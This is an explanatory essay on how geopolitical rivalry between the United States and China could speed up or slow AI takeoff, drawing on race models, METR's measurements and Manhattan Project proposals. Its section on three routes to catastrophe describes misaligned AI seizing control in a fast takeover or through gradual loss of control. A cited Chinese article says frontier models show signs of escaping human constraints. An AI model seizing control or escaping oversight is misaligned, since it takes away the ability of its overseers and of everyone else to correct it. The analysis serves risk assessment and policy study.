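# Geopolitical rivalry as a cause of faster or slower AI takeoff

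## What sets the speed of AI takeoff, and where politics enters

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from matching human AI researchers to far surpassing them. Its length matters because it is the time people would have to notice that a system is dangerous, fix it, or agree on what to do about it. That length depends on how many chips exist, how quickly algorithms improve, and how much AI systems can contribute to building their successors. Most writing on takeoff treats these as facts about the technology, but governments can change some of them, and their rivalry gives the United States and China reasons to do so. A state can pool its companies' chips into one project, block the sale of chips abroad, threaten a rival's data centres, or agree with that rival to go slower. How much each of these actions speeds up or slows down takeoff depends on which input to AI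 progress it affects.

"Takeoff speed" means how long takeoff lasts once it begins, and the "timeline" is the time from now until it begins. The two are easy to confuse, but a longer timeline can come with a faster takeoff. Suppose that in one world takeoff begins in January 2028 and lasts four years. In another, governments forbid companies to let AI systems do AI research until January 2030, but chip factories keep running and human researchers keep working. When the ban ends, the AI systems that take over the research have several times more hardware to run on, and takeoff lasts one year. The second world starts takeoff two years later but reaches far-superhuman AI in January 2031, a year before the first.

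In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, reported that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) took this as strong evidence that AI will soon do all of AI research, but became only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating until it reached superintelligence.

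### The inputs to AI progress

Physical compute is the processing capacity that a developer uses to train, run and experiment with AI. Analysts often measure it in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability the developer gets from a given amount of compute. A better training method, for example, might reach the same result with a third of the chips. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. To illustrate with round figures, if physical compute grows 4x a year and efficiency grows 3x, effective compute grows 12x.

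Efficiency gains take research labour to think of improvements and chips to test them. Testing also takes serial time, because some steps can't start until others finish. If an experiment needs a three-month training run and the next experiment depends on its result, a thousand extra researchers won't bring the second result forward by much.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, used this picture to work out how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. Only the efficiency part of effective compute has sped up, so it must have more than doubled its pace. In the round figures above, doubling the overall pace means growing 144x a year instead of 12x. Chips still supply 4x, so efficiency must supply 36x, which is a little over three times its old pace on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own range is 2 to 3 times.

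Labour has to grow by more than the speed-up it produces. Cotra assumes a Cobb–Douglas model, a standard formula in economics, with equal weights, so research output is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute for experiments. With the chips fixed, quadrupling labour only doubles output, and efficiency gains that come 2 to 3 times faster need 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra therefore arrives at a very uncertain estimate of about 10x the labour. Informal reports from Anthropic's staff put the figure at about 12x.

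That large amount of extra labour only doubles progress, so productivity figures should not be read as takeoff speeds.

### The feedback loop and the condition for acceleration

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Davidson breaks this loop into three links: more capable AI supplies more research labour, more labour raises total research effort, and more effort produces more capable AI. A weakness in any link can keep the loop from accelerating.

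According to Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, writing for the research organisation Forethought in 2025, the loop can accelerate without new chips only if software doubles more than once for each doubling of cumulative research input. "Software" here means algorithmic efficiency, and cumulative research input means all the research effort ever put into improving it. If *r* is the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles, the condition is *r* > 1.

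To see why one is the dividing line, suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and software twice as good does twice as much research per month. Say the first doubling of cumulative research takes six months.

With *r* = 2, software has become four times better by the end of those six months, so research runs at four times the pace. The next doubling of total research needs twice as much work as the last one, which at that pace takes three months. The doubling after that takes six weeks, and in theory the whole infinite series fits inside a year, though physical limits would end it well before infinity. With *r* = 1, software improves as fast as the work grows, so every doubling takes six months. With *r* = ½, progress continues but slows, because software improves only 1.4x while the work doubles. The next doubling takes about eight and a half months, and the one after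 that takes a year.

If *S* is the level of software and *R* the cumulative research input, then *S* = *R*^*r*. Research accumulates at a rate proportional to *S*, so the time *R* takes to double is proportional to *R*^(1−*r*). As *R* grows, that time shortens if *r* is above one and lengthens if *r* is below one. But *r* could start above one and fall below it as algorithms approach the best that a given chip can run.

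A loop that fails the condition can still be dangerous. Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster even if it does not accelerate afterwards, and thinks people could not handle that pace.

### The compute bottleneck

The most serious objection to a software-only takeoff is that experiments need chips. A million AI researchers can produce a great many ideas, but if the number of chips stays the same, those ideas must wait to be tested. In the Cobb–Douglas model, extra labour always helps somewhat. Davidson attributes a stronger view to some economists, who think labour and compute substitute for each other so poorly that research advances only as fast as the slower-growing input. If so, adding AI researchers would make little difference until more chips arrived.

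Even the milder model raises the threshold for *r* to two if better software multiplies labour but not the supply of experiments, because research effort then grows only with the square root of *S*. Better software may also let experiments use less compute, for example by letting researchers learn the same thing from a smaller training run, which would lower the threshold. Much of the disagreement about takeoff speed is about how far small experiments can substitute for large ones.

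Davidson points out that labour had accelerated at Anthropic while the growth of compute had not, and that progress had roughly doubled anyway. Strong bottleneck views imply that this shouldn't happen. But a bottleneck could still slow progress later, which Davidson considers the most plausible version of the bottleneck view. Some algorithmic improvements may also appear only at larger scales of training, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips would never find them. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the following twelve months, though its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

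Which side is right matters a lot for geopolitics. Chips are physical goods made in a few factories, and a government can count them, buy them up, refuse to export them or bomb the buildings that house them. If experiments are the bottleneck, a government that controls chips can control the speed of takeoff. But if software alone can sustain the loop, a country that loses its supply of new chips halfway through takeoff can continue with the ones it has.

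Governments have less control over the other inputs. They can affect research labour through visas and security clearances. Secrecy slows the spread of algorithmic ideas between companies and countries, and espionage speeds it up. Serial time is the hardest input to shorten, since a government cannot order a three-month training run to finish in one month. Governments can easily lengthen serial time by requiring a month of testing before each new model goes into use.

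### Level, growth rate and stop

Conflict can affect any of these inputs in three ways. It can raise or lower the input's level once, change its growth rate, or impose or remove a stop. The table shows effective compute as a multiple of today's, using the earlier round figures of 4x a year for growth in physical compute and 3x a year for efficiency.

| Years from now | No change | One 4x jump in compute today | Compute growth raised from 4x to 8x a year | Compute growth halted |
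|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 48 | 24 | 3 |
| 2 | 144 | 576 | 576 | 9 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 6,912 | 13,824 | 27 |
| 5 | 248,832 | 995,328 | 7,962,624 | 243 |

A single 4x jump is worth 6.7 months, whether measured after one year or five, because effective compute growing at 12x a year takes that long to quadruple. The lasting change in growth yields less effective compute than the jump at first, the same amount after two years, and eight times as much after five. Raising the growth of efficiency from 3x to 6x a year would produce the same column, since effective compute is a product and it doesn't matter which factor's growth rate doubles. A country that loses three quarters of its chips overnight and then resumes its old growth likewise falls 6.7 months behind its old path.

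So it matters a great deal whether a policy mainly affects level or growth. Merging several companies' chips into one national project would abruptly raise that project's level. A war that closed Taiwan's chip factories would mostly slow growth, because the chips already in data centres would keep working.

The table's division is not clean, because it leaves out a feedback loop. Chips also run experiments, so a jump in their number speeds up research too. In Cotra's square-root model, four times the experiment compute doubles the pace of efficiency gains, from 3x a year to 9x, until ideas get harder to find. The effect is larger during takeoff. If AI systems do all the research, four times the chips run four times the AI researchers and four times the experiments, and each later step takes a quarter of the time. The year-long takeoff in the *r* = 2 example then shrinks to three months, if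 serial time does not limit it. The same seizure or pooling of chips would move progress ahead by about half a year on the trend before takeoff, but could cut takeoff itself to a quarter of its length.

A one-time jump in AI progress is hard to distinguish from a change in the growth rate while it is happening. A 2025 forum post, *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, makes this point about an earlier speed-up, when developers rapidly scaled up reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by attempting tasks and receiving a score. If that expansion stopped once it had caught up with the rest of training, the post argues, its only effect would be a one-time shift of the long-run trend forward by less than a year. The data on Anthropic could reflect both a jump and faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of the company's models and found that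 a jump with the arrival of the large Mythos model fitted well if the slope afterwards was also 1.63 times the old one. However, the graph has few points, and several different lines fit them.

Stops tend to be partial. A government or company can halt one input while the others continue, as in the last column of the table, where efficiency still triples every year. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov (2026) studied a similar case by comparing downloadable models with equal pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before its later stages of training. Their capabilities still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%). If the leading closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a cap on pretraining loss would at most halve the speed of progress.

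A pause can also create an overhang, which allows a sudden jump when the pause ends. An overhang is unused potential, such as idle chips or untried algorithms. Suppose a treaty bans large training runs for a year, while factories keep making chips and researchers keep refining algorithms in small experiments. When the ban ends, the first developer to start a large run could have up to 12x the effective compute of the last model before the ban. If the treaty also stopped the factories, the figure would be at most 3x. Whether a pause makes takeoff safer therefore depends heavily on what it covers.

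### Three routes to catastrophe

A threat model is a specific way that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could cause a catastrophe. Three threat models matter for the cases that follow.

In a fast takeover, one AI system gets so far ahead during a short takeoff that it can seize control before anyone, including rival AI systems, can stop it. This is easier when one project holds much of the world's compute.

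Gradual loss of control does not require such a leap. Many AI systems of similar strength compete on behalf of companies, armies and governments, and these organizations hand over more and more decisions because those that refuse fall behind. There is no single day when the takeover happens, but people eventually find that they can no longer change course.

The remaining route is a sudden jump out of an overhang. The world looks stable, perhaps because a pause or a shortage is holding capabilities down. When that constraint ends, a developer trains a system far more capable than any its safety methods have been used on. Conflict between states may affect which of these routes is open and how soon, because it changes the size of the leading project and the amount of idle hardware.

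### The pace in late 2026

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by how long a task takes a human expert. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take the expert two hours. The horizon measures difficulty, and the model itself usually finishes much sooner. In METR's original plot, the horizon doubled every four months, or eightfold a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, updated the plot in November with tasks that would take people far longer and with more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained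 weaker at tasks that call for judgement than at coding, where a computer can check the answer.

METR's estimate of how fast AI time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

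AI also does best on tasks with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. Choosing what to study next is part of a researcher's job, so this is evidence against the idea that AI already matches human researchers across the board, and therefore that takeoff in the strict sense has begun. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used the companies' own data on real work, and a stricter standard of 80% success, to calculate that horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. A gap that size would put full automation of research later than the benchmarks suggest, but it does not show how fast takeoff would go afterwards.

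On 22 November, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which Pachocki (2026) published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5, accepting that this would show competitors where OpenAI stood. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

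That does not mean AI as a whole is improving seven times faster. Kaplan (2026) stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although later stages of training made the models far more capable. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts it, but OpenAI concedes that the sample of text is small. Broader capability indices show no matching break. METR tentatively suggests, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), that models differ in how well they turn additional output into better answers, so a gain in prediction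 may not immediately appear as a gain in capability.

The most direct evidence on the feedback loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that capabilities at the company were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research probably explained most of the increase. The public measure behind this estimate is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

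In a November 2026 entry of *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's doubling of pace may be a gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's pace doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody attributed that speedup to AI agents doing research, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds the same speedup around the arrival of reasoning models on three of its four measures. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025. If nostalgebraist's explanation is right, each company sped up once, for a reason that won't recur. On METR's reading, the faster pace comes from the models' work on research, and better models should raise it again. The public data fit either explanation,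 and Anthropic has withheld the evidence that persuaded METR.

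## A formal model of an AI race and why it makes pausing costly

A government or company can lengthen takeoff by stopping to test each AI system before building the next. The usual objection is that a rival will use the time to get ahead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this objection into a small mathematical model, which later models of AI races build on. The paper was written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016.

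### The rules

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so any increase in safety slows the team by an equal amount. The team with the highest score finishes first. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect the outcome, because their AIs come too late.

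Each team values its own safe success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds losing to a safe rival. Enmity ranges from 0, where the team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, where a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

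They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

### Two teams that know each other's capability

Suppose the leader's capability exceeds the follower's by *d*, and both teams know it. The leader chooses safety *s*, and the follower decides whether to overtake.

If the follower lets the leader win, the leader's AI is safe with probability *s*, and the follower then gets 1 − *e*. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). To overtake, it has to make up for its lower capability by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Its expected payoff is then also just below *s* − *d*, because it values its own safe success at 1. The follower is indifferent when

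*s*(1 − *e*) = *s* − *d*

which simplifies to *se* = *d*, or *s* = *d*/*e*. If the leader takes more safety than this, the follower gains by overtaking. If it takes less, it runs a risk it didn't need to run. So the leader settles at *d*/*e*, or at 1 if *d*/*e* is larger than 1. This is the formula that Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team, though they state it without the algebra.

With a lead of *d* = 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.2, so the chance of disaster is 80%. If *e* is 0.4, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, and the chance falls to 50%. If *e* is 0.2, it can maintain complete safety.

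The teams could reach these values through many small cuts to safety. In the *e* = 0.4 case, suppose the leader starts at complete safety. The follower can overtake by dropping to just under 0.8, the leader can retake first place with a tiny cut, and the two can keep alternating this way. The cuts stop when the leader is at 0.5 and the follower at 0.3. The follower could win by cutting again, but its payoff would be just under 0.3, and it already gets 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 by losing.

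### More teams and more information

In the full model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ. When μ is large, teams tend to differ a lot in capability, so skimping on safety rarely changes who wins. When μ is close to zero, almost any cut in safety can win the race, and the only equilibrium is for every team to take no precautions.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three levels of information. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when *e* = 1 and μ = 2.

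| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Extra teams raise the danger partly because the runner-up is likely to be closer to the leader. When everyone's capability is public, the average lead is a third of μ with two teams and a sixth of μ with five. Extra teams can lower the danger when each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams take risks and the winner is less likely to be weak. At *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five then raises the chance of disaster from 19% to 44% if μ is 2, but lowers it from 4.7% to 4.0% if μ is 4.

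Surprisingly, teams in the model can take more risks when they know where they stand. A team that has no idea where it stands can't tell whether cutting safety will change the outcome, and it bears the added risk even if it was going to win anyway. A follower that knows it is slightly behind can see exactly how much safety it must cut to get ahead. By this reasoning, OpenAI's publication of its pretraining loss might make the race more dangerous. But Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can destroy the trust that teams would need to reach an agreement. Public information can also be safer than private information when both enmity and μ are low.

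The model also leaves out war, where ignorance about who is ahead may be harmful. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles. Two states could go to war because each wrongly believed it was ahead.

### Safety as time

The model has no time variable, so it does not cover takeoff speed. Disasters in it result from precautions that the winner skipped, and its numbers would be the same whether takeoff lasted a week or a decade.

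The model bears on takeoff under an interpretation that goes beyond the paper. Suppose the only drawback of safety work is the time it takes, and complete safety would take twelve months. The lead is then how many months later the follower would finish if both teams did equal safety work. With a lead of *L* months, under the formula, the leader can spend *L*/*e* months on safety, up to the full twelve.

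A leader that is three months ahead can therefore delay for three months at *e* = 1 without giving the follower a reason to overtake it. At *e* = 0.5 it can delay for six months, which is longer than its lead. The follower could overtake by doing just under three months of safety work, but its AI would then be safe only a quarter of the time. If it lets the leader finish, the AI is safe half the time, in which case the follower gets half the value of a win. Both options are worth 0.25 to the follower.

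*Beyond the Race* (2026), in Green European Journal, cites some estimates that the best Chinese AI is three to six months behind the best American AI. On this interpretation, an American leader could delay for three to six months at maximal enmity and for six to twelve months at *e* = 0.5.

On this reading, rivalry removes delays that a lone developer would have chosen. If the fastest possible takeoff lasts 12 months and complete safety adds another 12, a developer without rivals would take 24 months. With the same technology, but with a rival three months behind and *e* = 1, it would take 15 months.

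Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024 without the mathematics. Rendall and colleagues recount that he wanted the United States to stay ahead partly so that it could "cash in" parts of its lead to get safety right, but they doubt that it would. The Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI, but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would share its makers' aims. In the model, the leader always devotes as much as it can to safety, but a real leader might keep developing AI without doing so.

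The number of months is also less fixed than it appears in the formula. A follower that learns from the leader's published models may slow down when the leader stops publishing, or it may steal the leader's work and catch up at once. Takeoff can also lengthen the lead. In the earlier example, a project with four times the chips went through takeoff in three months instead of a year. If the leader has that advantage and starts three months before the follower, it finishes a year earlier. It would gain most of that lead during takeoff, when its systems are also becoming dangerous.

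Safety depends on the pace of progress as well as the length of any one pause. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) observe in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the pace of progress, each generation of AI is at the frontier for half as long. Safety researchers then have half the time to study it, or to use it for their own research, before a more capable one replaces it.

### How much the follower fears a disaster

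*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert et al., 2026) argues that self-interest alone can lead states to stop racing. In its model, two states each choose to race or pause. A state that races gains some speed, but if it wins, its AI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses can still win later, and its AI is then safe. The stronger state doesn't always win, because nobody knows exactly what superintelligence requires.

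A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe −*C*. If losing to a safe rival is worth 0 and the outcome is fairly predictable, their formulas give these results:

| *C* when the states are equal | *C* when one leads by 0.2 | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Below 1.4 | Both race |
| Does not occur | 1.4 to 3.6 | The leader pauses, the follower races |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur | Both pause or both race, depending on trust |
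| Above 8.9 | Above 3.6 | Both pause |

A *C* of 1.6 means that the gap between losing and catastrophe is 1.6 times the gap between winning and losing. A government that thinks AI could kill everyone might easily see the outcomes this way. But between 1.6 and 8.9, two equal states pause only if each expects the other to. More uncertainty about who will win makes pausing easier, because a small gain in speed then changes the odds less. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2.

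Allowing a very large *C*, which Roussel and colleagues present as a departure from the older model, is largely a change of scale. If catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win 1, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, then a *C* of 4 in the table is equivalent to an enmity of 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Enmity therefore depends on fear of disaster as well as hostility, so a government's *e* will fall if it comes to fear disaster more, even if it likes its rival no better.

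The *e* in *d*/*e* is the follower's, because the follower decides whether to overtake. How long the United States can pause without being overtaken therefore depends on how bad China's leaders and companies think an American victory would be compared with a catastrophe. In the table, when one state leads by 0.2 and *C* is 2, the leader is frightened enough to pause, but the follower races anyway.

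Roussel and colleagues believe that the perceived cost of catastrophe is rising, although they concede that there still seems to be little room for a moratorium. They cite a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, polls of Americans, President Biden's executive order on AI safety and the founding of several national safety institutes. Most of this evidence concerns Western experts and the American public, so we can infer little from it about how the follower perceives that cost. President Trump also revoked Biden's order on his first day in office.

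### What the winner gets

Enmity also depends on what victory would allow the winner to do. The argument for racing usually assumes that the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate every other state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list this as one of four assumptions behind the case for racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at every mental task. The others are that AGI is feasible soon, that national security depends on who gets the advantage, and that someone else is racing or will race.

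The paper starts with payoffs that favour racing whatever the rival does, then adjusts them to reflect one argument at a time. The numbers are illustrative, so only the order of the payoffs matters.

| | Neither races | Only you race | Only the rival races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Adding the risks of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Doubting that the winner can dominate | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
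| Adding the gains from cooperation | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The first row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would be better off if neither did. The last row is a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if it expects the other to cooperate.

The second row reflects several separate dangers. Even if researchers learn to build AI that does what its makers intend, someone could still misuse it, a rival could start a preventive war, or competing institutions could gradually hand control to AI systems. Laws and treaties against these dangers take time, and faster AI research does little to speed up legislatures.

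Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that being one generation ahead may not be enough for domination, and that a much larger lead would be hard to keep. Competitors can train on a leader's outputs, steal its models or sabotage its data centres. A rapid intelligence explosion could produce a larger lead, but it would also raise the chance that people lose control of the leading system, in which case no state would have the advantage.

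In the older model, if followers can always catch up, losing is less terrible and *e* falls. But the lead *d* also falls, so the leader may not be able to take any more safety precautions than before.

The final row also partly supports racing, because a state that is certain its rival will race still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't endorse racing even then, since extinction might be far worse than domination by a rival. Their main reply is that no rival is certain to race, and that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to do so. The dispute therefore depends largely on what China is doing.

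### Whether China is racing

China's published plans do not describe a race to superintelligence. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that the government's main AI strategy, AI+, never mentions AGI and focuses on using AI across industry. China's five-year plan, released in March 2026, mentions exploring "development paths" for general AI but does not commit to one. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's compute, which a serious state-led attempt at AGI would require.

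President Xi Jinping told a Shanghai conference in July that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation rather than one country's solo, according to *让人工智能不断增进全人类福祉、推动人类文明进步* (2026), a commentary by the state news agency Xinhua (新华社). Such speeches are weak evidence that China is not racing, because a government that was racing might say the same. China's exports are better evidence. Osaji's *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (2026) argues that Beijing wants influence through cheap models that anyone can download and does not assume that the country with the most powerful model will dominate. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' different priorities partly to constraints on their industry, so these priorities could change if the constraints eased.

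Chinese companies' goals for AI are more ambitious than the state's plans. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa notes that DeepSeek and Moonshot, two leading developers, both name AGI as their goal. A leaked transcript of a meeting with investors in May showed that DeepSeek's founder was committed to AGI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, another developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies take human-level AI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Many Chinese researchers expect progress to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, so they may not be preparing for a sudden takeoff driven by software.

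Some in China also seem to fear a disaster. 求是网's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), published in November on the website of the Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, warns that AI undergoing an intelligence explosion could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. It adds that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. jacquesthibs reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the warning the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. If China's leaders agree with the warning, their *e* is lower than the American argument for racing assumes. But it may be only the journal's view, and the article does not call for a slowdown.

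The United States is not racing consistently either. Trump has written that whoever wins AI wins, but Rendall and colleagues note that his administration has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. Several of its officials doubt that AGI is near. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concluded in 2025 that no race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in frontier systems and researchers still moved between countries.

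There is fairly good evidence that the Chinese state had not organised a race for superintelligence by late 2026. This is only partly reassuring, because the teams in the model do not have to be states. A company three months behind, whether Chinese or American, can limit an American company's pause without any help from its government.

### Why believing in a race can start one

A leader chooses its safety level based on what it thinks the follower will do. Suppose an American project has a lead of 0.2 and believes that China is racing with an enmity of 1. It chooses a safety level of 0.2 and accepts an 80% chance of disaster. If China was never going to overtake it, the project could have chosen complete safety and still won. The mistake is hard to notice because the project wins either way and can credit the victory to its haste.

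American companies have reasons to encourage the belief that the US is in a race with China. Transformer reports that they have cited China when asking for government contracts and opposing regulation. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had begun a Manhattan Project for AGI and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. Some people who warn of a race surely believe in it, and their case has become stronger as Chinese companies have grown more ambitious.

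The belief that the first country to reach superintelligence will dominate the others can also change what China does. If American leaders announce this belief, Chinese leaders have a reason to want superintelligence first, even if they had other plans. Such announcements also weaken people in China who argue for caution. Transformer reports that at a Shanghai meeting in the summer of 2025, a participant complained that the new US AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, had made things very hard for Chinese advocates of safety rules.

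Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, applies this reasoning to a US crash programme. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended an American "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The journalist Garrison Lovely found that the commission's report cited no evidence that the Chinese government intended to build AGI for a decisive advantage. Mateusz argues that such a programme might provoke China into the race it was meant to respond to, much as the original Manhattan Project led the Soviet Union to build its own bomb.

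## A Manhattan Project for AI

A crash programme is the most direct way for rivalry to speed up takeoff, because it lets a government change several inputs to AI progress at once. The government can buy more chips, pool the chips that companies already have, and give AI data centres priority for electricity. Such a programme is usually compared to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Pooling chips would now matter more than the money that this comparison brings to mind.

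### Where the idea came from

According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years before Aschenbrenner brought it to wide attention in June 2024 with his essay series *Situational Awareness*. In the essay *IV. The Project*, he predicted that the US government would be running an AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He did not think this required outright nationalisation, since the companies might work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do.

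Aschenbrenner argues that private companies can't stop Chinese spies from stealing a trained model, and that their chief executives shouldn't control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He hopes to use a lead over rivals to work on safety, but the lead would have to be long because developers may need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion. A country two years ahead could pause for that long, but he thinks one two months ahead would keep racing. He doesn't expect a treaty to provide the time, because each side has a strong reason to cheat if a few months' lead brings lasting dominance. Much of this depends on the winner being able to dominate everyone else, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute.

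That November, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) made the crash programme that Mateusz criticises the first of its 32 recommendations. All twelve commissioners voted for the report, which proposed multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX rating" for the goods those companies need. DX is the highest priority grade for American defence orders, and suppliers must fill DX orders before any others. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios (2025) that the project would have to work through contracts with AI companies, and that the commission had more or less left the details to the executive branch.

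The commission therefore recommended funding and priority, whereas Aschenbrenner also expected the companies to merge. Whether they merge greatly affects how much a project would speed up AI.

### What the government has done since

The Genesis Mission is, in name, the closest thing to an American Manhattan Project for AI. President Trump launched it on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order compares the mission to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition, but the mission's main purpose is to apply AI to science. The order directs the Department of Energy to combine federal supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in one platform, for work on problems such as fusion and new materials. The Department of Energy (2025) says the goal is to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The department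 must also list the computing resources that industry partners could offer, but the order doesn't require any company to hand over its chips.

The Genesis Mission's budget is small for a crash programme. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion by July. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of GDP in its peak year, equivalent to about $122 billion in 2025. Even if the agencies spent the whole $5 billion in one year, that would be about 4% as much. Some of the money may not be new. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Darío Gil, who leads the mission, has disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to it.

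The government's language has changed more than its policy. At the end of September 2026, Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). An official project with "super intelligence" in its title may therefore be ordinary AI research. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the government now says that the country is in a race for super intelligence and intends to win, and it names Genesis as the flagship programme.

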